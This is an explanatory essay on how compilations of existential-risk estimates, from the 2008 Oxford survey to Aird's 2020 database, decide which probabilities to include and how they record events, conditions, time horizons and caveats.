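# How compilations of existential risk estimates choose and record their figures

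## What a list of risk estimates has to decide

Estimates of existential risk are probabilities that people give for the end of humanity or a comparably severe disaster. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers have published such figures since at least the 1990s, ranging from the results of long calculations to remarks made in conversation. A compilation gathers these figures from many sources into a list, table or database. The collator is whoever builds the compilation, and the estimators are the people, surveys and studies whose probabilities it includes.

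People act on the figures. The researcher Michael Aird, who built one of the compilations, announced it under his forum name in *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020). He bet that most of his readers had seen extinction figures from one informal 2008 survey, and he believed those figures had played a part in his own change of career. Readers can't check a probability of human extinction against past cases, but they can check whether a table entry matches what the estimator said. Whether it matches depends on a few choices that the collator often makes without stating them.

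### Which event

Much of the later literature builds on a definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. An existential catastrophe is the event itself. Extinction, the death of all humans, is one of Bostrom's four classes. Humanity might also survive but never reach the level of technology it could have ("permanent stagnation"), reach that level in an irreparably bad form ("flawed realization"), or reach it in a good form but later ruin its prospects ("subsequent ruination").

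Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers use the term "existential catastrophe" in different ways, and gives cases that a definition limited to extinction would miss. One is a nuclear war that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. Another is a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world.

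A global catastrophe has a much lower threshold. Baum (2009), reviewing the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that its editors set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where Bostrom worked, gave an earthquake that killed 10,000 people as an example of a disaster too small to qualify. A United States statute of December 2022, published on govinfo, defines "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction. This definition excludes a permanent world dictatorship, which is a standard example of an existential catastrophe among philosophers.

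So a person can give a 20% probability to a global catastrophe before 2100, 8% to an existential catastrophe and 3% to extinction without contradicting herself. The five-point difference between the last two figures is the probability she gives to people surviving in a world that has permanently lost most of its potential.

Estimates of a risk can depend on how severe a disaster the question describes. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses of the chance of disasters of different severity before 2100. For weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, the median answers were 25% for at least a million dead, 10% for at least a billion dead and 5% for extinction. Someone compiling a list who recorded the first figure as the extinction estimate would overstate it by a factor of five. For superintelligent AI,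 the medians were 10%, 5% and 5%, so confusing a billion deaths with extinction would produce the same number and the mistake would be hard to notice.

Careful people mix up these events too. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published a table of risk estimates in his book *The Precipice* in March 2020. Robert Wiblin, interviewing him that month for the podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), introduced the table as chances of human extinction within the next hundred years. In his answer, Ord described his total of one in six as the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact, whether because of extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilization. He also dates a catastrophe by its point of no return. Warming that became unstoppable in 2090 and killed the last people in 2300 would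 therefore count toward Ord's total, but not toward an estimate of the chance that no one is alive in 2100.

Bostrom himself also treats estimates of extinction as estimates of existential risk. He calls estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century fairly typical, but the two figures in his supporting note, 19% and 9.5%, are both for extinction. This does little harm, because a person's probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as their probability of premature extinction. A collator who records an estimate of existential catastrophe as one of extinction, however, overstates the risk of extinction the estimator believes in. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, makes this error easy to make, since people often give a figure without specifying the event or the period.

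### Getting in, and getting written down

A complete record of an estimate needs to include who gave it and when, the event it concerns, the period it covers (its horizon), any condition attached, the value, and the basis. Even the value can be ambiguous. In the spreadsheet that his post announced, Aird (2020) recorded two figures from users of the forecasting site Metaculus, a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, for the chance that no humans will be alive on 1 January 2100.

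A list of estimates probably misleads readers most when it omits the basis for each figure. Ord's table puts all its estimates in one column, including one in a million for asteroids and comets and one in ten for unaligned AI. The asteroid figure draws on the work of astronomers, who think that four asteroids wider than ten kilometres have near-Earth orbits and that they have found them all, though Ord still had to guess how people would fare after an impact. The AI figure rests on Ord's judgment. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to confine his subjective estimates to that table, and that he did not expect his pages on each risk to compel readers to accept his number. A method tag, which records whether a figure came from a survey, a model, the historical record or personal judgment, would show readers this difference. It could also flag an offhand remark, a figure that someone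 gives in passing without a worked-out basis.

A collator first decides whether a figure belongs in the table, a step called inclusion. The collator may state the inclusion rule or leave readers to infer it. The next step is coding, which means filling in these fields based on what the source says.

A compiler can include a statement in the list without assigning it a number. In July 2020 a commenter offered Aird a quotation in which the physicist Frank Tipler said he now thought humans would be wiped out this century. Aird added the quotation but left the value cell empty. He replied that one could read Tipler as meaning "more than 50%", but that people who say something will happen may only mean that it deserves more attention.

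The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year in calculating a discount rate. Bostrom converted this to 9.5% a century and set it beside the survey result. Aird left it out, reasoning that it was not meant as an estimate. Both read the clearly stated figure correctly but disagreed about whether to include it. If the coding is careful, a loose inclusion rule does limited damage because readers can discard the weak rows themselves, but careless coding makes the strong rows unreliable too.

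### On what condition

An unconditional estimate is the probability that an estimator gives to an event, all things considered. A conditional estimate is the probability of the event on the assumption that something else holds. Ord's one in ten for AI contains both, and he took it apart for Wiblin and colleagues. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. Given that they do, he saw an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition in charge of its future, which leaves 20% that it does not:

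P(loss of control) = P(creation) × P(loss of control, given creation) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The full formula also has a term for losing control to such a system when nobody has created one, which is zero. A collator could write either of these two entries from the same few sentences of Ord's.

| Field | Unconditional entry | Conditional entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Toby Ord | Toby Ord |
| When | March 2020 | March 2020 |
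| Event | Humanity loses control of its future to AI | Humanity loses control of its future to AI |
| Horizon | This century | The transition, if it comes this century |
| Condition | None | People create something more intelligent than humanity |
| Value | 10% | 20% |
| Basis | Personal judgment | Personal judgment |

A list can correctly quote Ord's estimate as either 10%, which is unconditional, or 20%, which is conditional. Without a field for the condition, the two entries look like a contradiction or a change of mind. The choice of figure also affects his rank, since he would appear less worried than an estimator with an unconditional figure of 15% if the list used 10%, but more worried if it used 20%.

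Mixing the two kinds also hides what people disagree about. Someone who shares Ord's 20% but thinks such a system is 90% likely to be created arrives at 18% overall. In a column of unconditional figures, that person appears nearly twice as pessimistic as Ord, although the two agree about how dangerous the transition would be.

Some conditions are harder to notice than this one. Ord's total of one in six assumes that humanity will respond to the risks to some degree. If people carry on mostly ignoring them, his guess is about one in three, and he remarked that perhaps this should be the headline figure. He kept one in six as his main estimate because "business as usual" is hard to define, and a probability normally means a best guess about what will actually happen. It seems right for lists to prefer such best guesses too, but a collator still has to find out whether each estimate is one,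 and many estimators never say.

### Over what period

Estimates for different horizons need a common unit before anyone can compare them. The usual method assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the annual risk is h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the stated probability over n years, gives

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

and the risk over a century is then

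1 − (1 − h)^100.

The 2008 survey's median estimate for extinction from all causes is 19% before 2100, a horizon of 92 years. The chance of survival is 0.81, its 92nd root is about 0.9977, and so h is about 0.23% a year. Raising the unrounded root to the hundredth power gives about 0.795, a century risk of about 20.5%. Aird's spreadsheet gives the same result to two decimal places, 20.47%.

The extra point and a half comes entirely from the assumption of constant risk. The respondents gave no opinion about the eight years after 2100. The risk in those years might be well above 0.23% a year if they expected most of the danger late in the century, from technologies that did not yet exist, or close to zero if they expected humanity either to fail or to reach safety by then.

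Ord does not treat the risks he ranks highest as constant over time. He said in 2020 that he did not really think unaligned AI or engineered pandemics could cause a catastrophe the following year, though they well could over the next hundred. Even asteroids fit the formula poorly over any particular century. Ord put the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid hits Earth at about one in 1.5 million in an average century, but at no more than a hundredth of that in the next one, because astronomers have plotted the orbits.

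The time horizon may also be unclear. Ord used both "the next 100 years" and "this century" when explaining his AI figure. In March 2020, about 80 years of the century remained. If his 10% covers only those years, the formula converts it to 12.3% per hundred years, but if it runs to 2120, it stays at 10%. The difference is small compared with Ord's own uncertainty, but readers can't tell that from a table that gives the converted figure to a decimal place.

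### How the caveats get lost

Hedge drift is the gradual loss of an estimator's caveats as other people repeat a claim. It can happen without any dishonesty, and tables are especially prone to it because a cell that holds only a number leaves the caveats out.

The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent". That implies a risk of 30% or more, and Aird recorded it as "at or above 30%". His conversion formula takes a single number, so the column that feeds it holds a plain 30%, which converts to 6.89% per century. In October 2021 the Wikipedia article *Global catastrophic risk* also gave a flat 30%, without Leslie's "perhaps", and explained it as around 9% per century on average. That doesn't match the 30%, since dividing by five gives 6%, and a steady 9% per century would compound to about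 38% over five centuries.

Something similar happened to Ord's total within a single row of Aird's spreadsheet. Ord presents his estimates as having the right order of magnitude, but in the spreadsheet "~1 in 6" becomes "~17%", then "17%", then "17.00%" in the century column. Aird quotes Ord's warning in the notes at the end of the row, but anyone who copies only the numbers loses the warning.

News coverage can drop a figure's qualifications before a collator sees it. The headline of TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* attributes a 50% estimate to one of ChatGPT's creators. The researcher, Paul Christiano, had said on a podcast that "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. On the same podcast, he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover. The article includes both remarks, but the headline omits the "maybe" and the reference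 to human-level systems. A collator working from the headline would record an unconditional 50% with no time frame.

The first of the main compilations is the appendix to a 2019 article by Beard and colleagues. Aird's database followed in April 2020, and others made copies and data feeds from it up to 2022. The research group AI Impacts produced a table in 2023. The last two are lists of p(doom) figures that have grown since 2023, one on Wikipedia and one by the campaign group PauseAI.

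## Academic lists up to 2019: claims sorted by method

For years, the most quoted figures for the risk of human extinction came from the 2008 survey that Sandberg and Bostrom reported. The respondents were participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford from 17 to 20 July. The Oxford Martin School's event page, *Conference: "Global Catastrophic Risks"*, mentions leading experts on different risks and topics from nuclear terrorism to supernovae, so a specialist in comets might have supplied a figure for superintelligent AI.

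Besides the 5% each for extinction from superintelligent AI and from nanotechnology weapons, the survey's medians were 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear wars, 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident, 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. These eight medians add up to 17.58%, close to the 19% for extinction from all causes, but they are not a breakdown of that figure. "All wars" already includes nuclear wars, and the medians of separate questions need not add up to the median of the total.

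Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results with a grain of salt, partly because they had left out non-responses, some of which might have meant zero. Suppose nine people answer 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and four others leave the line blank. The median of the nine answers is 5%. If the four blanks meant zero, the median of all thirteen is 2%.

People used the survey anyway. Aird, writing as MichaelA, pointed to three articles by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that refer to it. Other researchers also used it in their estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used its pandemic medians in a 2017 paper on biosecurity, while acknowledging its weaknesses. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong relied on it in their 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential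 risk assessments* that the survey is that report's only source for the probability of unknown risks. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of an unknown risk causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse within a hundred years at 0.1%. But Sandberg and Bostrom give no probability for unknown risks and only mention that several respondents suggested adding such threats to the list.

### From 32 entries to 67

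Thomas Rowe and SJ Beard, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wanted to know how people arrive at probabilities for catastrophes. They worked from a list of claims that they had collected, which is an appendix to the 2018 working paper. To compile it, they searched three catalogues: a list of resources that Bruce Schneier compiled in 2015, the bibliography of the Pamlin and Armstrong report, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding publications on existential risk. They then followed up works cited and asked colleagues. The appendix has 32 entries under 11 headings.

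Starting from another report's bibliography left Rowe and Beard's list heavily dependent on a few sources. Ten of the 32 entries come from Pamlin and Armstrong, and theirs is the only entry under four headings (ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences). The 2008 survey has its own entry under AI and is also one of the sources for four of the Pamlin and Armstrong entries and for the one by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Treating these six entries as six opinions would count the same questionnaire several times. Readers can trace the overlap through Rowe and Beard's footnotes.

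The larger list, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2019), followed on 3 December 2019 and reviewed 67 claims across 13 kinds of hazard. It added the doomsday argument, which infers humanity's prospects from our position in human history, and hazards such as solar storms and particle physics experiments. Beard and colleagues reissued the article in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.

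Beard and colleagues give a total of 67 claims in their summary and 66 sources in the text. Each "source" is a numbered entry rather than a publication, so the 2008 survey counts as five (9, 19, 30, 41 and 56). Beard and colleagues report that 45% of the 66, or about 30 entries, rely at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The 2008 survey alone accounts for roughly one in six of those entries.

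### What qualified

Both inclusion rules are loose, especially the later one. Rowe and Beard covered extinction, the collapse of civilisation and other catastrophes "of an equally significant impact". The 2019 article covers any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with extinction or collapse. Beard and colleagues acknowledge including some claims made without considering severity, because the scenarios have interested scholars of existential risk. They warn that the severity of these scenarios is still to be determined, and Seth Baum's published reply to the article expresses that point as a formula.

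Such a rule can admit figures that don't measure existential risk, as two entries in the working paper show. One is a 4% chance per year of an influenza pandemic, which compounds to about 98% over a century. It appears under a heading where Rowe and Beard call extinction from such pathogens extremely unlikely. The other, under climate change, is a 5% chance that warming by 2100 stays below two degrees. Anyone who copied the number without its sentence would report a 5% risk, when the source implies a 95% chance that warming reaches at least two degrees.

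Beard and colleagues give more precise reasons for leaving things out, which they record in their notes. They omit a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations, because its result depends on a variable to which its authors assign no value. They omit a 2018 model of nuclear war by Baum and others because it does not give an overall probability. They also omit an extinction estimate by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel because they consider it an illustration of a method rather than a serious estimate.

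That last rule seems right in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of the *Stern Review*'s extinction figure, which Aird left out on much the same grounds. Rowe and Beard themselves describe Nicholas Stern's figure as chosen so that his audience would not find the discount rate too low, yet it appears in both lists, as number 11 in the 2019 article.

MichaelA found a number of estimates that the 2019 appendix lacked, and guessed that they were missing because they came from places like 80,000 Hours articles. But the 2019 article states no rule against informal web sources, and its appendix includes at least two estimates from them. Number 10 is the extinction question on Metaculus, which the working paper mentioned only in a footnote and which had 96 participants in February 2018. Number 16 is a forecast of nuclear war by people with strong forecasting records. The data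 behind it are not public, and Beard and colleagues cite them through *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The gaps may be due more to the search starting in catalogues of literature than to any decision to exclude blogs and interviews.

### The method field

Each entry in the working paper has three fields: source, probability and methodology. There are no fields for the event, the time horizon or any condition, so these appear only if the wording of the probability includes them. Rowe and Beard give an annual chance of one in 10 million for an extinction-level asteroid impact and quote the original figure, "1 in 100,000", next to it. The two figures agree only if the original covers a century, but the entry doesn't state the period.

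The methodology field often runs to a paragraph, and readers can use it to find mistakes in the field above it. In one AI entry, Rowe and Beard record a mean probability of 18% that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extinction. But the survey question, which they reproduce under methodology, words the option as "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 18% is therefore the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction.

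In the 2019 article, Beard and colleagues go through the methods one at a time, and their notes attach the numbered claims to each. The six nuclear war claims, numbers 12 to 17, show the variety:

| Number | Estimator | How the estimator got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Martin Hellman | Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of events |
| 13 | Anthony Barrett and colleagues | Fault tree, a diagram of the ways a failure could come about |
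| 14 | Carl Lundgren | Historical record |
| 15 | Project for the Study of the 21st Century | Survey of experts |
| 16 | Good Judgment Project | Forecasts by people with strong records |
| 17 | Alexey Turchin | Historical record |

Assigning a method to a claim is also a coding decision. The working paper lists Lundgren's claim as Bayesian statistical reasoning, which updates a prior belief using evidence, while the 2019 article lists it as frequentist analysis, which works from how often something has happened. Estimates that share a method can still differ widely. Beard and colleagues note that two estimates of the risk from research on dangerous pathogens differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both use the same simple model. Ron Fouchier, who produced the lower estimate, assumed much better laboratory safety than the historical data implied.

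Two entries in the working paper show why recording each estimate's method is useful. Rowe and Beard list Stern's estimate as a 10% probability of human extinction by the end of the century. Barrett and colleagues put the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the annual risk stayed constant, that range would become about 0.1% to 99.9% over a century. If the figures were listed without their methods, Stern's 10% would look much firmer than this range.

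The methodology fields show that Stern's figure is a subjective choice for a particular purpose, with no calculation for a reader to examine. The 10% is also approximate, since his 0.1% a year compounds to 9.0% over the 94 years from 2006 to 2100. Rowe and Beard filed the figure under climate change, while noting that it has nothing to do with climate change. In the 2019 numbering it is listed beside other estimates of overall extinction risk.

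Barrett and colleagues' range is wide, but readers can examine the inputs behind it. One input is the yearly rate of crises between the two countries, for which they assume a triangular distribution with a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.06. Its mean is the average of those three numbers, 0.027, or one crisis every 37 or 38 years. The 0.02 and the 0.06 both come from Hellman, who counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, only one of which did. Numbers 12 and 13 are therefore not independent.

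Hellman had also left out some candidates, including the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973, because he did not want to seem alarmist. A reader can add those two and recalculate, which would not be possible with Stern's 10%. Hellman's own result stays at 1/50, because the rate of possible triggers rises from 3/50 to 5/50 while the share that became a full crisis falls from 1/3 to 1/5. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the maximum rises from 0.06 to 0.10 and the mean crisis rate rises from 0.027 to 0.04, an increase of about half.

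### Did the 2008 survey have a time frame?

Beard and colleagues wrote their entries more carefully than most collators, but people still dispute some of them. Aird, who took many of his database's entries from the appendix, attached a note to the survey's 5% estimate for AI. The note survives in a copy of the entry in the data file *xrisk questions*. In it he quotes the appendix, "Note that for these predictions no time frame was given", and adds that he thinks this is incorrect but isn't certain.

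The survey report supports Aird. Sandberg and Bostrom's opening paragraph describes the question as the chance of disasters of different types "before 2100", without limiting the date to some of the types. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website describes the survey the same way. In the results table, though, only the row for overall extinction repeats the date. The error may have come from someone reading the table and concluding that the AI row had no time horizon.

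Rowe and Beard had recorded the date correctly a year earlier. Their 2018 entry lists 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI before 2100, and a footnote also gives the nuclear war and nanotechnology figures as "by 2100". The only reason to doubt the date is that Sandberg and Bostrom describe the questionnaire without reproducing it, so the form might have been less clear than their summary, though that seems unlikely.

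The number of respondents is harder to settle. MichaelA noticed that the appendix lists 13, while Sandberg and Bostrom give no number. They plot the individual answers as grey dots, so Beard and colleagues may have counted the dots or asked for the number.

Readers need the date to compare the AI figure with others. If the risk is constant, a 5% risk over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100 converts to 5.4% per century. Without a time frame, readers would have to assume one to convert the figure, and those who assumed that the respondents meant the next 500 years would get 1.0% per century.

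## The community database of 2020: what it admits and what it leaves out

Aird, writing as MichaelA, announced his database on 15 April 2020, a few weeks after Ord's *The Precipice* came out. He predicted that people would rely on Ord's figures as they had relied on the 2008 survey, perhaps for another dozen years. He had thought they did so because almost no other estimates existed, and this worried him for two reasons. People were choosing causes and careers based on very little information. They might also anchor on the few numbers they had seen, which would pull new estimates towards old ones and make the agreement look like evidence.

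He therefore set out to list "all quantitative estimates I could find" of existential risks and similarly extreme outcomes, including those in informal sources such as interviews and forum comments. He hoped that many figures would influence readers in different directions, so that their effects would roughly cancel out, and that large disagreements would become visible. The first link in his post leads to a version of the spreadsheet with the questions but no answers, so that readers could write down their own numbers before seeing anyone else's.

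The figures' anchoring effects cancel out only if some figures push a reader's estimate up and others push it down. Aird himself warned that estimators are mostly people who already worry about existential risk, and that many had probably seen one another's numbers. Because twenty figures from one circle of acquaintances look like twenty independent opinions, they might anchor a reader more firmly than a single figure would.

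Aird's hope about disagreement seems better founded. A copy of the spreadsheet dated 20 May 2020 has nine rows for AI, with estimates from 0.05% (James Fodor, a critic of Ord's estimates) to 50% (the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris). Fodor's figure covers only one route to catastrophe. Still, someone who knew only the survey's 5% and Ord's 10% would be unlikely to guess that estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

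Aird found the appendix by Beard and colleagues only after he had started his own list, and he wondered whether it made the list pointless. He carried on, partly because he had seen the 2008 figures many times but had never seen most of the appendix's figures, and partly because he could keep a spreadsheet up to date. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a forum post about Baum's reply to Beard and colleagues, he called their article very useful for building the database.

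The database is a community project in that anyone could suggest an entry by commenting in the spreadsheet or under the post. Aird went through the comments and copied in what he accepted, so he alone decided what to include.

### Three sheets

The main sheet holds what Aird calls "existential-risk-level estimates". These are estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe or extinction, or of how much some danger lowers the expected value of the future. He tried to include only unconditional estimates on this sheet and put conditional ones on a second sheet. A third sheet covers less extreme outcomes, such as a nuclear war or a disaster that kills a billion people.

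Ord's view of nuclear war is spread over all three. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, which is on the third sheet, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%, which is on the second. Multiplying them gives the 0.1% on the main sheet:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

A reader can't tell from the main sheet alone whether Ord thinks the war is unlikely or thinks humanity would probably recover from it.

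Aird barely filled the third sheet, because the estimates that belonged there were further from his main concern and he thought people could find them easily enough on their own. He listed the relevant claims from the 2019 appendix only by number, almost fifty of the 67. These include numbers 12 to 16, which all concern nuclear war. As a result, the calculations by Hellman and by Barrett and colleagues, whose inputs readers can examine, appear only as reference numbers in a side column.

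Sorting by event is reasonable, but it makes the main sheet rely more on personal judgment. Nobody has data on whether a nuclear war would end humanity's prospects, so every nuclear figure on that sheet includes a guess about that. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, based his annual probability of nuclear war on the work of Barrett and colleagues. He then multiplied it by an estimate of the damage a war would do to the long-term future. That estimate came from a survey he had sent to 31 researchers, which received seven replies, including his own.

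A commenter called ofer doubted whether unconditional estimates help anyone decide what to do. Suppose Alice tells Bob there is a 5% chance that everyone will die from some cause. Her figure already allows for whatever Bob and the rest of humanity will do about it, so Bob can either accept it or take the more comfortable view that Alice is a crackpot. If she says the chance is 10% unless humanity takes the danger seriously, he has more reason to think about it.

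Aird answered that Alice could give more figures: 5% on her current expectations, 1% if people try somewhat harder than she expects, and less than 0.1% if they try as hard as they should. He also noted that the 10% version doesn't rule out that the risk might be 10% even if humanity takes the danger very seriously. Unconditional figures also help people decide which dangers to prioritize. Someone who learned that AI was a hundred times riskier than engineered pandemics would want to act differently from someone who learned the reverse.

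They didn't settle how many people in Bob's position would dismiss the 5%. But Aird's answer depends on having the conditional figures, and in May 2020 his conditional sheet had six rows, compared with dozens on the main sheet.

### The columns

Each row has eight columns. Six give the estimator, the date, what was estimated, the value, the source and any notes. The other two record the answer to "Have I properly read the source myself?" and whether the appendix by Beard and colleagues includes the estimate.

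The last two columns, which show whether Aird had properly read the source and whether the estimate is in the appendix by Beard and colleagues, are the best feature of the layout. In May 2020 the block for total risk had twelve rows. Aird admits to not having properly read the source for seven of them, including Leslie's 30% and the 1% from Metaculus, and all seven are in the appendix. Readers can therefore take a "no" followed by a "yes" as a sign that Aird probably took the figure second-hand and may have repeated any mistake by Beard and colleagues.

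Aird spotted one possible mistake from a quotation alone. Beard and colleagues seem to treat Fergus Simpson's figure of 0.2% a year as a risk of extinction, but the words they quote are "global catastrophic risk". Aird pointed this out in the notes but left the row on the main sheet, although a figure for global catastrophe would belong on the third sheet.

The database has a column for the event but none for the method or reasoning behind an estimate. Aird refers readers to the original source or the appendix for context, and recommends the appendix for its detail on methods. But six of the nine AI rows, including Ord's, Fodor's and Shlegeris's, are not in the appendix, so readers of those rows have to rely on the notes or follow the link. When another commenter, amandango, asked for more comparable forecasts and more detail on the thinking behind them, Aird agreed but said he would first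 want people to be clear about what they were predicting, and his choice of columns follows the same priority.

The May 2020 copy also has five columns for the number of years, the probability as a plain number, the annual and century equivalents, and a quality weight. Only the total-risk block has values in these columns. Whoever made the copy probably added them, since Aird mentions converting estimates to percentages in the introduction but doesn't mention converting them to a common period. The century figures of 20.47% for the 2008 survey and 6.89% for Leslie come from these columns, so they may not be Aird's.

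### Which figures got in

Aird stated the scope of each sheet but did not give a full rule for what to include. His decisions suggest that a figure qualified if he could read it as someone's actual view of the chance of an existential catastrophe, regardless of where the person had stated it or how little work had gone into it.

Ben Garfinkel's entry shows how informal a source could be. Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum about a podcast episode when someone asked for his estimate of existential risk from AI. He replied that he currently put it between 0.1% and 1%, and Aird added this to the database. NunoSempere (2021), in *Daily commit*, copied the entry into a data feed with a note that gives the setting and Garfinkel's words but no reasoning.

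A rule that admitted only published estimates would have excluded one of the lowest AI figures Aird had. At the time he knew of only one lower, Fodor's. He told Garfinkel he did not mean to suggest that outliers deserve more scepticism.

Aird was stricter about which events an estimate could describe. He left out the 2019 appendix's several figures for how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, because an impact might not cause an existential catastrophe. In September 2020 Pablo Stafforini, a frequent contributor to the forum, offered him a combined forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, with a median date in January 2047. Aird kept it out of the spreadsheet because it did not directly estimate the chance of a catastrophe. He thought such forecasts deserved a similar spreadsheet of their own, and wrote to AI Impacts, which already had a dataset of them, to ask whether it could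 make it easier for people to suggest additions.

Aird did not apply this test consistently. The third sheet includes Ord's 50% estimate for the creation of something more intelligent than humanity, which is also a forecast about when AI will arrive. Presumably Aird included it because Ord had used it to reach his 10% estimate for catastrophe.

Some figures on the main sheet are partly or wholly about survival. Ozzie Gooen wrote in a forum comment that he thought it fairly likely, "(>20%)", that sentient life would last for billions of years, and the sheet lists this under total risk. J. Richard Gott's 5% combines the 2.5% chance his method gives of humanity ending within 5,100 years with the 2.5% chance it gives of humanity thriving beyond 7.8 million years.

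When the event was unclear, Aird sometimes left the figure out. The AI researcher Adam Gleave had answered a question about the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm". Aird could not tell whether this meant the chance that harm occurs or the chance that a risk exists, or how much harm would count. Someone who sees a 40% chance that AI turns out to be dangerous, and a 10% chance of harm if it does, would put the chance of a risk at 40% but the chance of harm at 4%.

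Aird left out Gleave's answer, which AI Impacts included in its 2023 table. His third sheet does record two other figures from the same interview. Gleave gave a 10% chance that AI safety is about as hard as a caricature of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view suggests, and a 20–30% chance that the problem more or less solves itself.

### A prediction without a number

Frank Tipler's entry has the opposite problem. It contains a quotation but leaves the value cell empty, because Tipler gave no figure. He predicted that humans will be wiped out this century. Stafforini found the prediction in William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*, and Aird added it with some hesitation.

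Aird doubted that "will" meant more than 50%, and said that the lack of a number made him less confident that the speaker had thought about the matter for more than a few seconds. Tipler might have meant extinction, or only the end of civilisation as we know it. Aird admitted that he had similar doubts about people who do give numbers, and that many of the predictions already in the database were unclear about what they were predicting.

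Leaving the cell blank seems right. If Aird had written ">50%", readers would have taken his interpretation for Tipler's estimate, and omitting the statement would have removed one of the most pessimistic opinions he had found. But an entry without a number is easy to lose. NunoSempere's data feed of March 2021 has no row for Tipler among the total-risk estimates, probably because a feed of probabilities has no place for such an entry.

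### Did the speaker mean it?

Aird also left out figures he suspected people had offered only as illustrations. The AI researcher Andrew Critch once said he would bet, at 99.99%, that an asteroid would not drive humanity extinct. Aird thought Critch had given the number to make a point and might give quite a different one if asked properly. It was also unclear whether Critch meant this century, this century provided that nothing else kills everyone first, or ever. For similar reasons, Aird omitted a 2014 photograph of a whiteboard covered in estimates at the Future of Humanity Institute, and several models whose authors seemed to have picked cautious or convenient inputs.

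This test is hard to apply from the outside. Aird included Christiano's 10%, although Christiano called it "kind of a random number" and said he would give different answers if asked again. Aird also included Fodor's estimates, although Fodor wrote that readers should not take them very seriously and that he gave them largely to illustrate how far he disagreed with Ord. The database even includes a statement by 80,000 Hours that spending $100 billion might cut extinction risk by one percentage point, which Aird wasn't sure was a genuine guess or "purely for the sake of illustration". The Critch figure may have failed the test because it was doubtful on two counts.

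Aird changed his mind about at least one figure. In May 2020 he had doubts about Ord's "business as usual" risk, because Ord's book compares it to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, which might have been "somewhat poetic". By March 2021 the note on Ord's total directed readers to the conditional sheet for this estimate. Ord had said in his podcast interview that his guess was about one in three, which makes it less likely that the comparison was only poetic.

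Aird also left out surveys that asked ordinary Americans, recruited through the online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, how likely they thought human extinction was. He was less interested in what the general public thinks, though he wondered whether he should include the surveys anyway. In one of them, with 395 participants, the median answers were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500.

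This rule selects estimates by who made them, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of listing everything or with the row for Metaculus, where anyone can register a forecast. The public's estimate of 5% for the next hundred years would not have stood out among the total-risk rows.

Readers can check most of these decisions because the May 2020 copy ends with a list of sources Aird had left out or not yet dealt with, usually with his reasons. Some entries say only that a paper or post may have relevant estimates and that he hasn't read it. Without this list, readers couldn't tell whether Aird had rejected a figure or never looked at it.

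### What Aird would do differently

In May 2021 Aird wrote that, if he were writing the announcement again, he would probably discuss hedge drift. He regretted that the database drew more attention to people's numbers than to their exact wording and its context. He had tried to limit this by quoting caveats in the notes, but the notes are in the last column and many rows have none.

In December 2021 he still considered the post one of his most useful. He had made the database fairly quickly, within four months of first posting on the forum, and thought it "kind of crazy" that nothing much like it had existed before. By then he was working on a second compilation, the *Database of nuclear risk estimates*, and had seen ways to improve the first. He offered to share his notes with anyone willing to rebuild it, and said he could probably pay for very good work.

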